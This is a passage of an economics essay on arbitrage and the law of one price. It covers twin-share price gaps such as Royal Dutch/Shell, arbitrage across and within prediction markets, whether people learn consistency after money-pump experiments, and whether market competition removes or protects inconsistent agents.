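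Shares in foreign companies show how much conversion matters. American investors often buy them as depositary receipts, certificates for shares that a US institution holds in trust. If the receipts cost more than the shares, a financial firm can buy shares abroad, create new receipts and sell them for an immediate profit. *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (de Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009) cites earlier research showing that prices of the same share in two countries are typically within 1% of each other.

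The Indian technology company Infosys was an exception. Official barriers stopped Americans from buying its shares in Bombay, so they couldn't create new receipts. In March 2000, the receipts cost 136% more than the shares. Lamont and Thaler concede that they can't be certain this difference was irrational, because Infosys might have been more useful to Americans for spreading their risks. But they doubt that this could justify such a large difference.

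### Two shares in one company

Royal Dutch and Shell agreed in 1907 to run their businesses as one group while keeping separate shares. Royal Dutch shareholders received 60% of the group's cash flows and Shell shareholders 40%, so all the Royal Dutch shares should have been worth 1.5 times as much as all the Shell shares. According to Lamont and Thaler, Royal Dutch was 30% too cheap by this measure in 1981 and more than 15% too expensive in 1996. De Jong and colleagues put the average size of the gap between 1980 and 2002, regardless of direction, at about 10%.

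Both shares traded in large, open markets, and investors could sell either one short. Froot and Dabora (1998) found in *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* that the relative price of such twin shares moved with the markets where each share traded most. They considered several explanations, including currency movements, voting rights and the timing of dividends. Only differences in investors' taxes could explain any of the facts, and they didn't explain all of them. Froot and Dabora suggest that local changes in investors' mood may have moved the prices, or that investors were rational but something other than trading costs divided the markets.

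Some investors bought the more expensive share for reasons unrelated to its dividends. During the 1990s, American mutual funds owned billions of dollars of Royal Dutch shares even though Shell was cheaper. Royal Dutch belonged to the S&P 500, a list of large companies that many funds copy or measure themselves against. When the list's owner announced in July 2002 that it would remove foreign companies, the premium on Royal Dutch fell from 6% to 1%.

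To exploit the gap, a trader would buy the cheap share and sell the expensive one short. If Royal Dutch is 10% too cheap, the trader buys its shares for 90 and sells short Shell shares that carry the same income for 100. If the gap closes, the trader makes 10. Nobody could exchange one share for the other, so the trader would have to wait for market prices to change, and the gap could grow first. If Royal Dutch became 30% too cheap, the trader's shares would be worth 70, a loss of 20. A trader who had borrowed heavily and put up only 15 would be ruined, despite being right that the two shares were equivalent.

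De Jong and colleagues tested such trades on the twelve companies with this structure that existed for at least a year between 1980 and 2002. In one test, they opened a trade whenever a gap passed 10% and closed it once the gap fell below 5%, after allowing for trading costs. With no time limit, all 112 trades that had closed by the end of the data made money, though the slowest took about five years. When they ended every trade within a month, 140 of 288 lost money. When they waited for a gap to shrink from 5% to 1%, the longest trade took almost nine years.

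Traders could also face large losses while waiting for a gap to close. Unilever had twin shares too, and the gap between their prices was about 10% in January 1980, then widened to 39% before falling below 5% by May 1983. A trader who borrows to make such a trade has to provide more collateral as the gap widens, or sell part of the position at a loss.

As Lamont and Thaler explain, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that price gaps might persist or widen because losses could drive arbitrageurs out of business or frighten the investors whose money they managed. An arbitrageur in this position has to sell the cheap share and buy back the expensive one, which pushes their prices further apart. Arbitrageurs may therefore have the least money to correct prices when the gap is largest.

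The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had a $2.3 billion trade on Royal Dutch and Shell. In 1998, the price gaps it had bet on widened instead of narrowing, and it couldn't raise new money even though its strategy now looked more profitable. It reached an agreement with its creditors and eventually sold its holdings.

Even a small holding cost can make the trade unprofitable. Acadian's *TSMC*, an investment firm's note on a Taiwanese chipmaker, considers a 20% premium on the company's American receipts. If holding the trade costs 1% a year and the premium takes 21 years to disappear, the trader loses money, even if they were certain from the start that it would.

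The best evidence that waiting is the obstacle comes from companies that decided to merge their twin shares into one. De Jong and colleagues examined six such decisions, and each time the prices moved sharply towards parity around the announcement. The two shares already gave holders the same income, but traders now knew roughly when they would merge.

A fixed date doesn't make prices equal if traders can't sell the more expensive form. In March 2000, the technology company 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm and planned to give the rest to 3Com shareholders later that year, at about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least 1.5 times as much as a Palm share. On the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95 and 3Com at $82. Spotting the discrepancy took little computation, and several newspapers reported it the next day. But few Palm shares were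 available to borrow, so traders couldn't sell enough of them to correct the price, and the discrepancy lasted for months.

### The same question on different platforms

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Several platforms may offer contracts on the same event, but each writes its own description and rules for deciding the result. Unlike a company's shares, these contracts have no common identification code.

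Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, tried to find the matches among 102,275 events on ten platforms between 2018 and August 2025, leaving out sports. Comparing every event with every other would have involved on the order of 10^10 pairs, so they narrowed the search in stages:

1. They kept only pairs on different platforms, in the same one of twenty subject categories, and open for trading at overlapping times. This left about 10,000 candidates for each market.
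2. They converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and kept the 20 nearest candidates.
3. A language model discarded the pairs that were clearly incompatible. It then compared the full rules of the remaining pairs to work out which results would make each contract pay.

The last stage identified pairs of contracts that were equivalent or where one implied the other. For example, if J. D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election, a Republican wins it. Altogether, the language models processed about 200 million tokens, or word fragments. This took far less computation than the exponential search that makes the hardest arbitrage problems infeasible.

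About 6% of events were related in some way to an event on another platform. Gebele and Matthes had good enough price data from seven platforms. Among the most heavily traded combinations, prices typically stayed 2–4% away from parity after trading costs, a figure that includes contracts where one implies the other. Many pairs of equivalent contracts offered a riskless profit almost the whole time both were open, but many others almost never did because fees offset the price difference.

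As with Royal Dutch and Shell, nobody can exchange one contract for the other. Suppose a contract that pays if an event happens costs 52 cents on one platform, and a contract that pays if it doesn't costs 45 cents on another. A trader who buys both pays 97 cents and receives $1 either way, a gain of about 3%. That is an excellent return if the event is a month away, but if it is two years away, the gain is only about 1.5% a year, and the trader can't use the money in the meantime. A price difference of a few cents may simply be the payment traders require for tying up their money.

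Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who started in 2022, always entered the equivalent pair with the highest annual return, and held it until it settled. After trading costs, the trader made 1,219% in 800 days over 15 trades. This suggests that some price gaps were far larger than a fair payment for waiting. But we can't tell from a percentage return how much money a real trader could have invested before moving the prices.

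Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps mainly to the lack of a shared way to identify events, which platforms would need to let traders offset one contract against another. That fits the evidence, but other obstacles also separate the platforms. Kalshi, for example, mainly serves Americans, while its rival Polymarket operates under different legal restrictions. Gebele and Matthes accept that these differences contribute to the gaps, but we can't tell from their data how much would remain if every trader could use both platforms.

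### When two contracts only look equivalent

Kalshi and Polymarket offered contracts on the highest temperature in New York City. Kalshi used measurements from a weather station in Central Park, whereas Polymarket used those from LaGuardia Airport, where the temperature is often different. Both the language model and a human checker misclassified this pair.

Suppose a trader buys one contract that pays if Central Park's high is at least 40 degrees and another that pays if LaGuardia's high is below 40. If the high is 39 in Central Park and 41 at LaGuardia, the trader loses both bets. The contracts are worded almost alike but are on different outcomes, so pricing them differently need not be inconsistent.

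Gebele and Matthes report a false-positive rate below 2%, but even 2% would be expensive. A trader who made 3 cents on each of 98 real matches and lost 97 cents on each of two false ones would make $1 in total, compared with $3 from 100 real matches.

Even the largest market of the period had this problem. In the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket's contract on Donald Trump paid if the major media networks declared him the winner, while Kalshi's paid if he was inaugurated. Before election night, the two prices differed by an average of about 3 cents after costs, and sometimes by as much as 7. Gebele and Matthes treat Trump's inauguration as implying that the networks had called the race for him, although they note that the networks could conceivably have declared him the loser before he took office. If inauguration did imply a network call, Polymarket's contract covered slightly more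 cases and could fairly have cost slightly more, so a gap in that direction wouldn't by itself be an arbitrage opportunity.

### Matching contracts on one platform

Traders on a single platform use the same currency and follow the same rules, and the platform groups many related contracts together. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) studied Polymarket questions settled between April 2024 and April 2025. For 7,051 of 17,218 questions, "yes" and "no" together seemed at least once to cost noticeably less than the $1 they were certain to pay.

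Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made about $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket. About $10.6 million came from "yes" and "no" contracts on a single question, and $29 million came from groups of questions about mutually exclusive results, such as which of several candidates would win. Traders made only about $95,000 from links between separate markets, such as one on who would win an election and another on the margin of victory. A language model suggested 1,576 such pairs, of which the researchers confirmed 13, all concerning the 2024 US election. Most of the profit therefore came from relationships that Polymarket displayed to everyone, though trading was also thinner when prices in separate markets conflicted.

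In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) give a later and far lower estimate of $291,424 for markets settled in the same year. They count a profit only if a trader bought a complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or used Polymarket's conversion tool within about ten seconds of buying the contracts to be converted. Saguillo and colleagues grouped purchases made up to about an hour apart. Someone who bought "yes" at 40 cents and then, after the price had moved, bought "no" at 40 cents would have made a certain 20 cents. But they would have been at risk until the second purchase, so some of the $39.6 million may be the reward for successful bets.

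Gebele and colleagues also leave out trades between "yes" and "no" on a single question. Polymarket treats an order to buy "yes" at 60 cents as an order to sell "no" at 40 cents, and shows it under both names. They found only 20 mismatches between the two sets of orders in 308 million messages from one week in May 2026, and attributed them to technical faults. No adversary has to keep these prices consistent, because the platform turns both descriptions into a single order.

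Traders do have to keep prices consistent across a group of mutually exclusive results, and Polymarket helps them in one direction only. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win. One contract against A and one against B together pay the same as $1 in cash plus one contract on C:

| Winner | One contract against A and one against B | $1 and one contract on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 |
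| B | $1 | $1 |
| C | $2 | $2 |

If the contracts against A and B cost 60 and 70 cents, and a contract on C sells for 35 cents, a trader can buy the first two for $1.30, convert them into $1 and a contract on C, and sell that contract to end up with $1.35. The trader makes 5 cents at once and can use the money again.

If a contract on C costs only 25 cents, Polymarket has no tool for converting the other way, so the trader has to buy contracts on A, B and C, for 40, 30 and 25 cents, and wait until one of them pays $1. The profit is still 5 cents, but 95 cents are tied up until the result is official.

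Between April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues observed 36 episodes in which traders could have profited in the direction that had a conversion tool, and 2,098 in the other direction. In an earlier period, when Polymarket offered no conversion in either direction, the two counts were similar. They caution that the market also changed in other ways between the two periods, so the comparison doesn't prove that conversion caused the difference. But it fits the pattern among shares, where the prices of convertible shares stay within about 1% of each other while those of twin shares diverge for years.

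Conversions also accounted for 97% of the $1.12 million in arbitrage profit that Gebele and colleagues identified over the whole history they studied. The typical profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in mid-2024 to about 8 cents in early 2026, which suggests that more adversaries were competing for smaller gaps. Gebele and colleagues also built a prototype of the missing tool, so the remaining gaps may be due more to a design decision than to the traders.

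### Prices and minds

Two equivalent contracts can trade at different prices even if no trader values them differently. Suppose one trader would pay 55 for a contract on the challenger under any name, and another would sell it for 45 under any name. An adversary can sell "challenger wins" to the first trader, buy "incumbent loses" from the second and keep 10. This is a Dutch book against the market as a whole, but neither trader faces a sure loss or has violated description invariance, so neither has an inconsistency to correct. They disagree about the election, and each may trade on a platform the other never visits.

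We also can't infer from equal prices that the people trading at them value equivalent claims equally. The election agent values "challenger wins" at 55 and "incumbent loses" at 45. In a large market where other people's trading keeps both contracts at 50, it buys "challenger wins" and thinks it has gained 5, then sells "incumbent loses" and thinks it has gained another 5. The payouts cancel, so apart from trading costs it ends up where it started. Nobody can charge it 55 for "challenger wins" because it can buy the contract elsewhere for 50.

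Because of arbitrage, this agent no longer suffers the losses that were supposed to make it close its valuation gap, which is still 10. The investors who prefer odd-numbered shares could likewise keep that preference for life without paying extra. This protection depends on the agent accepting the market's prices. If it offers to buy at 55 and sell at 45, adversaries will accept both offers, and they will do so fastest in the most efficient markets.

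The people who buy Bayer have no such protection. On Lamont and Thaler's assumptions, they pay double for every bottle, and the extra money goes to the manufacturer. No trader can undercut the manufacturer by selling identical pills under the same name. The buyers might eventually notice the loss, but no one sells them a bottle at one price and buys it back at a lower one. The aspirin works, so they have little reason to suspect that they have overpaid.

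## Do people learn from being exploited?

The people who buy Bayer go on overpaying because they never notice a loss. An agent that does notice one may change, and others may change it or take its place. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) lists three ways the costs of inconsistency could affect an agent:

- The agent has a reason to reform its own preferences.
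- Whoever designs or selects the agent has a reason to make it more consistent.
- Consistent agents have an advantage when they compete with inconsistent ones.

Grace writes about AI systems and mostly discusses the first route, which requires an agent that can notice its inconsistency, care about it and act on it. She guesses that such an agent will usually end up close to where it started. If it would trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about 12 rather than start wanting something else entirely. She also concedes that the pressure can't be overwhelming, since hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans consistent.

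Economists have tested the first route on people, by taking money from inconsistent subjects and watching what they did next.

### One gamble at two values

Most of these experiments use preference reversal, in which people choose a safer gamble over a long shot but put a higher price on the long shot. This violates procedure invariance rather than description invariance, but an adversary can exploit it in a similar way, because people value the same gamble differently when choosing than when pricing.

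Sarah Lichtenstein interviewed a student who had done this, and she and Slovic transcribed the conversation. The long shot gave an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. The safer gamble gave a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. Both were worth about 385 points on average. The student chose the safer gamble all three times, but he priced it at 400 and the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. His choices imply that the long shot was worth less than 400 to him, which is more than 150 points below his last price for it.

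Lichtenstein talked the participant through a money pump in which he would buy the long shot from her for 550, swap it for the safer gamble and sell that back for 401. He accepted each step, saw that he would be 149 points behind, and agreed that his pattern of answers "ain't so good". But he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. He said that pricing the long shot at 399 would make him look rational, but it wasn't what the gamble was worth to him. He wouldn't be happier playing the long shot, either. By the end he hadn't committed to either change.

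He had lost only imaginary points. The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, suspected that reversals would disappear with real money and designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' finding. They paid one group a flat $7 and had another play or sell gambles for real money. In both groups, about 35% of choices conflicted with the subject's prices, excluding ties, according to figures in Braga's (2003) review of the research, *Preference Reversal*.

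Real money may have made little difference because reversals still cost subjects little. Glenn Harrison later estimated that inconsistency in such experiments cost them about 12 cents on a decision that was played out. Braga thinks this estimate is probably too low, because Harrison couldn't observe what the gambles were worth to people. Even if the cost was higher, nobody was trading against the subjects to exploit their reversals.

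### Trading against the reversals

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) made reversals more expensive. Their subjects chose one gamble from each of six pairs and priced all twelve, then did both tasks again. In some sessions, after each set of answers, the experimenter traded once against every reversal. Someone who chose the safer gamble over the long shot, but priced the safer one at $3 and the long shot at $5, had to buy the long shot for $5, swap it for the safer gamble and sell that for $3. They lost $2 of their $7 starting stake. Subjects knew that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but not that there would be a money pump.

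Braga reports these averages:

| | Without arbitrage | With arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per subject, first run | 1.89 | 2.42 |
| Reversals per subject, second run | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| Price difference per reversal, first run | $4.79 | $3.27 |
| Price difference per reversal, second run | $3.41 | $1.77 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. The number of reversals is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the arbitrage group reversed more often before anyone had traded against it and ended up about level with the group that nobody exploited. Multiplying the number of reversals by the price difference gives more favourable evidence. The product roughly measures what an adversary could take from the average subject, and it fell by about 64% with arbitrage and 37% without. So exploitation probably helped, but practice alone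 produced a reduction more than half as large. After losing money, subjects still reversed on about a quarter of the pairs.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the lesson harder to miss. They showed 83 subjects one pair of gambles at a time and immediately traded against any reversal for real money. The subject then had to repeat the same pair until the prices matched the choice.

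On the first pair, 29 subjects reversed, and they needed an average of 1.7 rounds of arbitrage to stop. Only 16 subjects reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third. By the third pair, the experimenters had exploited 40 subjects at least once. Only one of those 40 reversed again, compared with 6 of the 43 subjects they had never exploited, even though those 43 had been more consistent until then.

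However, as Braga points out, no one in this experiment ever played a gamble. Subjects could lose money through arbitrage but could never win a gamble's prize, so it didn't matter which gamble they preferred. They could avoid every loss by picking one at random and pricing it higher than the other. People evidently learn quickly to give answers that no one can exploit, but we can't tell from these answers whether they also came to value the gambles consistently.

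Both experiments also made the loss obvious, because subjects gave up money within minutes of answering and got nothing in return. The loss is similarly obvious to the reader who knows that the Tully and the Cicero are the same book, but not to the history student, who thinks each purchase has left him with a better book.

### Does the lesson carry over?

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003) found that subjects who had learned consistency under market-like discipline also became more consistent in hypothetical choices outside the market. Some of these choices concerned the chance of an experience in nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. Nobody could profit from these answers, so learning to avoid a particular trade with the experimenter can't be the whole explanation.

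The subjects stopped reversing mainly by lowering their price for the long shot, the remedy Lichtenstein's student had rejected. There is some evidence that the original price was the mistake. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) offered people a choice between each gamble and a fixed sum of money. They looked at 620 reversals in which the sum fell between the person's prices for the two gambles. In about two-thirds of these, the person chose the sum over each gamble, even though they had priced the long shot above it. Their prices for long shots were too high by the standard of their own choices, so lowering them would correct a mistake.

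But people could have given the same answers after learning a cruder lesson. Reversals usually go in one direction, so anyone who adopts the rule "ask less for long shots" will mostly stop reversing without comparing two valuations. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe a later study by Cherry and Shogren that fits either interpretation. People who had been through a money pump also tended to give lower prices for other low-probability gambles, which weren't part of a pair. Either way, the lesson was about gambles, and a reader who follows the rule would still pay 55 for the Cicero.

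The same study found that explaining money pumps with hypothetical examples had similar effects to running one, so subjects didn't need to lose anything to learn. Kim and Hoffman used no money pumps and let people watch the lotteries being played before they made any decisions. Their subjects then named selling prices that were consistent with their choices. Knowledge can therefore lead people to treat equivalent outcomes alike without anyone exploiting them. This is encouraging for the aspirin buyers, who could learn from the list of ingredients even though no trader can exploit them in both directions.

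### Following the price

Most people learn about prices in markets where nobody runs a money pump against them individually. *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) compares two explanations of why people seem to become more consistent in such markets. One is market discipline, in which people correct mistakes that have cost them money. The other is shaping, in which their valuations drift towards the prices they have seen, even if those prices carry no information about what the item is worth to them.

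Shaping, in which people move their bids or asking prices towards the market price, can look like learning. Suppose ten people bid for a coffee mug, and the highest bidder buys it at the second-highest bid. That price is near the top of the range, so shaping raises most bids. If ten people instead offer to sell a mug, and the lowest asker sells at the second-lowest asking price, shaping lowers most asking prices. The usual gap between what people would pay for a mug and what they would accept for it shrinks, although nobody has corrected a mistake.

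Knetsch, Tang and Thaler tested this in 2001 by changing the auction rule. Under the second-price rule, buyers' bids rose and sellers' asking prices fell. When the ninth-ranked bid set the price, bids fell and asking prices rose, so the gap widened. If people had simply been learning from the market what a mug was worth to them, the rule shouldn't have affected which way bids and asking prices moved.

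Shaping can also make preference reversals seem to disappear. In a 1996 experiment by Cox and Grether, subjects sold gambles in repeated second-price auctions. Among those who chose the safer gamble, the share who priced the long shot higher fell from 75% to 28% by the fifth round. But asking prices followed earlier market prices, which were low because of the auction rule. This would have affected long shots most, because people disagreed more about their value. Meanwhile, among subjects who chose the long shot, the share who priced the safer gamble higher rose from 8% to 33%.

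In a 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues had 175 students trade two lotteries in groups of five or seven, with six rounds in each auction. They set the price at the median bid so that it wouldn't pull bids up and asking prices down. The long shot gave a 19% chance of £18, and the safer lottery an 81% chance of £4. The average gap between a student's asking price and bid fell from £1.46 to £0.53 for the long shot, and from £0.60 to £0.40 for the safer lottery. But the number of students who showed preference reversals hardly changed, going from 59 in the first round to 61 in the last when judged by asking prices, and from 49 to 53 when judged by bids.

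An auction corrects only some mistakes. Suppose a lottery is worth £3 to a woman who bids £5. If the price is £4, she buys it and has reason to regret her bid. If the price is £2, she gets a bargain, and if it is £6, she buys nothing. In both cases a bid of £3 would have had the same result, so she has no reason to change. Nobody in the market also compares her price for a lottery with her choice between two lotteries, as an adversary would.

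Researchers disagree about how much price-following matters. *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* (Isoni, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) found that people's valuations moved systematically with price cues, including expectations that the experimenters had manipulated. By contrast, *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) found little sign of price-following but strong evidence that people cut their bids after bad outcomes. Moderate market experience eliminated the usual reversal, but with more experience, subjects began to reverse in the opposite direction.

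That overshoot is hard to explain if people were learning to value each gamble consistently, since they should have stopped changing their prices once those matched their choices. It is what we would expect if people lower a price whenever it has cost them money. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz take a more charitable view of the original reversals. They argue that when experiments reward truthful answers, stable preferences plus random error fit the data as well as any model could. But random error around stable preferences wouldn't produce a new bias after long experience.

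The evidence that people really learn to treat equivalent outcomes alike therefore comes mostly from the spillover experiments, which a simple rule about long shots could also explain. There is much better evidence that people learn to avoid a trade that has visibly cost them money.

### Learning outside the laboratory

Loomes and colleagues doubt that ordinary people often meet a money pump as transparent as the ones in these experiments, except in confidence tricks. They suggest that people protect themselves from such tricks more by simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email, than by making their preferences consistent. People with these habits refuse to deal, but their valuation gaps stay the same.

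Collectors who trade sports cards get more practice at trading than most people. According to Loomes and colleagues, John List found in 2003 that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among those with the most trading experience. But in an earlier study, he had found that professional card dealers made a different mistake by valuing a larger set of cards less than a smaller one.

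In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. But they describe the market in their subtitle as both a "catalyst for rationality" and a "filter of irrationality", which are different processes. Experienced traders may be consistent because they learned to be by trading, or because the inconsistent ones stopped trading.

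## Does competition remove agents that do not learn?

An agent that never learns from its losses may still lose out to agents that don't have them. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same return in every period, but one of them also loses a fraction e of its wealth each period to an adversary. After t periods, the ratio of its wealth to the other agent's is

(1 − e)^t.

| Loss per period (e) | Periods until relative wealth halves |
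|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 |
| 0 | never |

If each period is a trading day, 693 periods take less than three years, but if each period is a year, very few companies have lasted that long.

This can happen without the agent going bankrupt. If it earns 5% a period and loses 0.1%, its wealth still grows by about 4.9% a period, while its share of all wealth shrinks towards zero.

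In the model, the loss is a fixed share of the agent's wealth. Suppose instead that the agent starts with 10,000, earns 5% a period and always loses 10, which is what the election agent loses on one pair of contracts. The loss starts at about 0.1% of its wealth and becomes a smaller share as the agent gets richer, so its relative wealth never falls below 98%. An adversary that can choose the stakes will raise them as the agent's wealth grows, but people who overpay for aspirin don't buy more of it when their salary goes up.

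The model also assumes that the two agents earn equal returns. If the exploited agent earns 5.2% and the other earns 5%, the exploited agent still earns more after losing 0.1%. Its share then grows, and its inconsistency spreads along with whatever earns the higher return.

### Accuracy and consistency

Markets can also shift wealth between agents without an adversary. Suppose two traders bet every day on whether it will rain, and it rains on half of all days. Each trader splits all their wealth between a contract that pays if it rains and one that pays if it doesn't, in proportion to how likely they think each result is. Anna correctly thinks the chance of rain is 50%, and Ben thinks it is 55%.

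On a wet day, Ben has 55% of his wealth on the winning contract and Anna has 50%, so his wealth rises by 10% relative to hers. On a dry day he has 45% on the winner, so his relative wealth falls by 10%. One wet day and one dry day multiply his relative wealth by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. At that rate it halves in about 138 days.

The market selection hypothesis holds that markets take wealth from people with inaccurate beliefs. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves a general version for complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every relevant event. In such markets, whose share of consumption vanishes in the long run depends only on people's patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. All else equal, the survivors are people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs didn't exclude the truth. Among them, those who had fewer unknown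 quantities to learn about have an advantage.

This process rewards accuracy rather than consistency. Suppose a third trader, Clara, thinks the chance of rain is 55% when the contract is called "rain" but 45% when the same contract is called "not dry". If she invests half her wealth under each name, and both names trade at the same price, she ends up with equal amounts on wet and dry weather and keeps pace with Anna. Clara keeps her wealth even though she violates description invariance, while Ben, who satisfies it, loses his. She is lucky that her errors cancel out. If she only ever saw the contract called "rain", she would do exactly as badly as Ben.

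Blume and Easley also show that these conclusions may not hold in incomplete markets, where people can't trade on some events. One possible reason is that an optimist who can't bet on the particular events she expects may save more overall. If she spends 3% of her wealth each period and a better-informed trader spends 4%, the difference in spending raises her wealth relative to his by about 1% each period, which could outweigh the cost of her poor investments.

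Selection through trade therefore acts only on beliefs about events that people can trade on. Nobody sells contracts on how much a diner will enjoy beef labeled "lean", or on how much a ring would mean to its owner if it had never been her grandmother's. People may value such things inaccurately or inconsistently, but this affects their wealth only through what they buy and sell.

Later work has narrowed the hypothesis further. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) finds that it holds if there is an upper limit on either the economy's resources or people's aversion to risking a given percentage of their wealth, and concludes that it can't be extended much beyond those cases. According to *Market selection in large economies* (2019), attitudes to risk also matter when there are very many tiny traders, even if total consumption is limited. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic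 economies*, varied beliefs can last if some traders base theirs partly on the market consensus. In standard models, only the most accurate trader survives, so the market loses the accuracy it could gain by averaging people's opposite errors.

Some economists would also deliberately accept incomplete markets. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare market structures, including ones with borrowing limits or transaction costs, when people hold different beliefs. Limiting how much people can stake also limits how fast people with mistaken beliefs lose their wealth.

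### When adversaries compete

Adversaries compete with one another too, and this can protect the agents they would like to exploit. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives the example of a consumer, whom he calls Naif, living through three days. She starts with 3 units to consume on day 1, 2 on day 2 and 1 on day 3. Each day, she gives full weight to that day's consumption and half weight to any later day's:

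Day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

On day 1, she weighs days 2 and 3 equally, so she wants to consume the same amount on each. She doesn't foresee that when day 2 arrives, she will weigh it twice as heavily as day 3.

| | With one arbitrageur | With competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the day 1 trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
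| After the day 2 trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

An arbitrageur with no rivals offers her the smallest total consumption that she will accept. On day 1, she gives up some of her total in return for spreading the rest more evenly over days 2 and 3. On day 2, she gives up a little more to move consumption back from day 3 to day 2. She ends up with less on every day than she started with, and the arbitrageur keeps about a third of a unit.

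If several arbitrageurs compete, any who tries to keep a margin loses the agent's business to one who keeps less. With no margin left, the agent in Laibson's figures can exchange a unit on any day for a unit on any other. She still makes two trades that undo each other, but she ends up with what she had at the start. She is as inconsistent as before, but she loses nothing, so selection does not remove her.

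Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. They allow consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, however wrong, but assume that preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value a consumer gets from consumption in one period doesn't depend on her consumption in others. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers an alternative condition that gives similar protection.

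Laibson distinguishes two conclusions that economists have drawn from Dutch books. One is that inconsistent consumers will go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. The other is that inconsistent preferences must be rare, because we rarely see people ruin themselves this way. The theorem weakens both because, in competitive markets, inconsistent consumers don't go bankrupt through Dutch books, and we would see no Dutch books however many such consumers there were. *Looking for Evidence of Time-Inconsistent Preferences in Asset Market Data* (Kocherlakota, 2001) similarly argues that we can't tell from the prices of assets people can resell whether preferences are inconsistent over time.

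The protection is weaker if trading is expensive. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) find that transaction costs make Dutch books possible again, but only against people with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each of Naif's two trades cost 0.05, she would lose 0.1 to a broker. A consumer who foresaw that she would change her mind would make neither trade.

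Competition can also leave a consumer worse off without anyone exploiting her. If Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for days 1, 2 and 3, she again ends up with 3, 2 and 1. This is worse by the standards she holds on each day, although the total is still 6 and nobody has made a profit. But she enters day 2 with 3 units instead of 3.5, and over a longer life selection might shrink her share because she saves too little, as in Blume and Easley's results about patience.

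### Does the protection extend to descriptions?

Laibson and Yariv's theorem concerns preferences that change over time, so it doesn't directly apply to preferences that change with the description, but part of the reasoning carries over. In Laibson's example, each competitive trade exchanges things with the same market value, so Naif's holdings keep their value however often she changes her mind. Competition would also limit the losses of the reader who pays more for a book with Cicero's name on it. A dealer who buys the Tully at 45 and sells the Cicero at 55 can lose the reader's business to one who offers 46 and 54. If enough dealers compete, the margin falls until it is just enough to pay for the cover. The reader may go on swapping covers for years, but will lose little each time.

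Competition protects an agent from overpaying only if rivals can sell something that fits the description the agent overvalues. Laibson imagines someone who believes that eating an apple will save his life and so values an apple at $10 million. The mistake costs him nothing, because competing sellers charge him the same as everyone else. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farm knows this, the farm can charge him a fortune.

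Any seller can promise to deliver goods on Tuesday, so it is hard to monopolise Tuesday delivery, even when a consumer overvalues it. But a company can own a brand name, so people who overvalue the Bayer brand overpay for aspirin even though many other companies make it.

The agent must also be able to compare offers. Each day, Naif judges every offer by a single set of preferences. The election agent has two valuations at the same moment, so we can't predict which offer it will accept without knowing how each seller will describe the contract. If it listens to one seller at a time and accepts any offer that sounds good, each seller is briefly a monopolist, because the agent never hears the better offers elsewhere.

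### Customers nobody gains by teaching

A company could also try to win customers by telling them how its rivals exploit them. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this may not be profitable. In its example, a room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but later spend $20 on them. The extras cost Hilton nothing to provide, so competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80.

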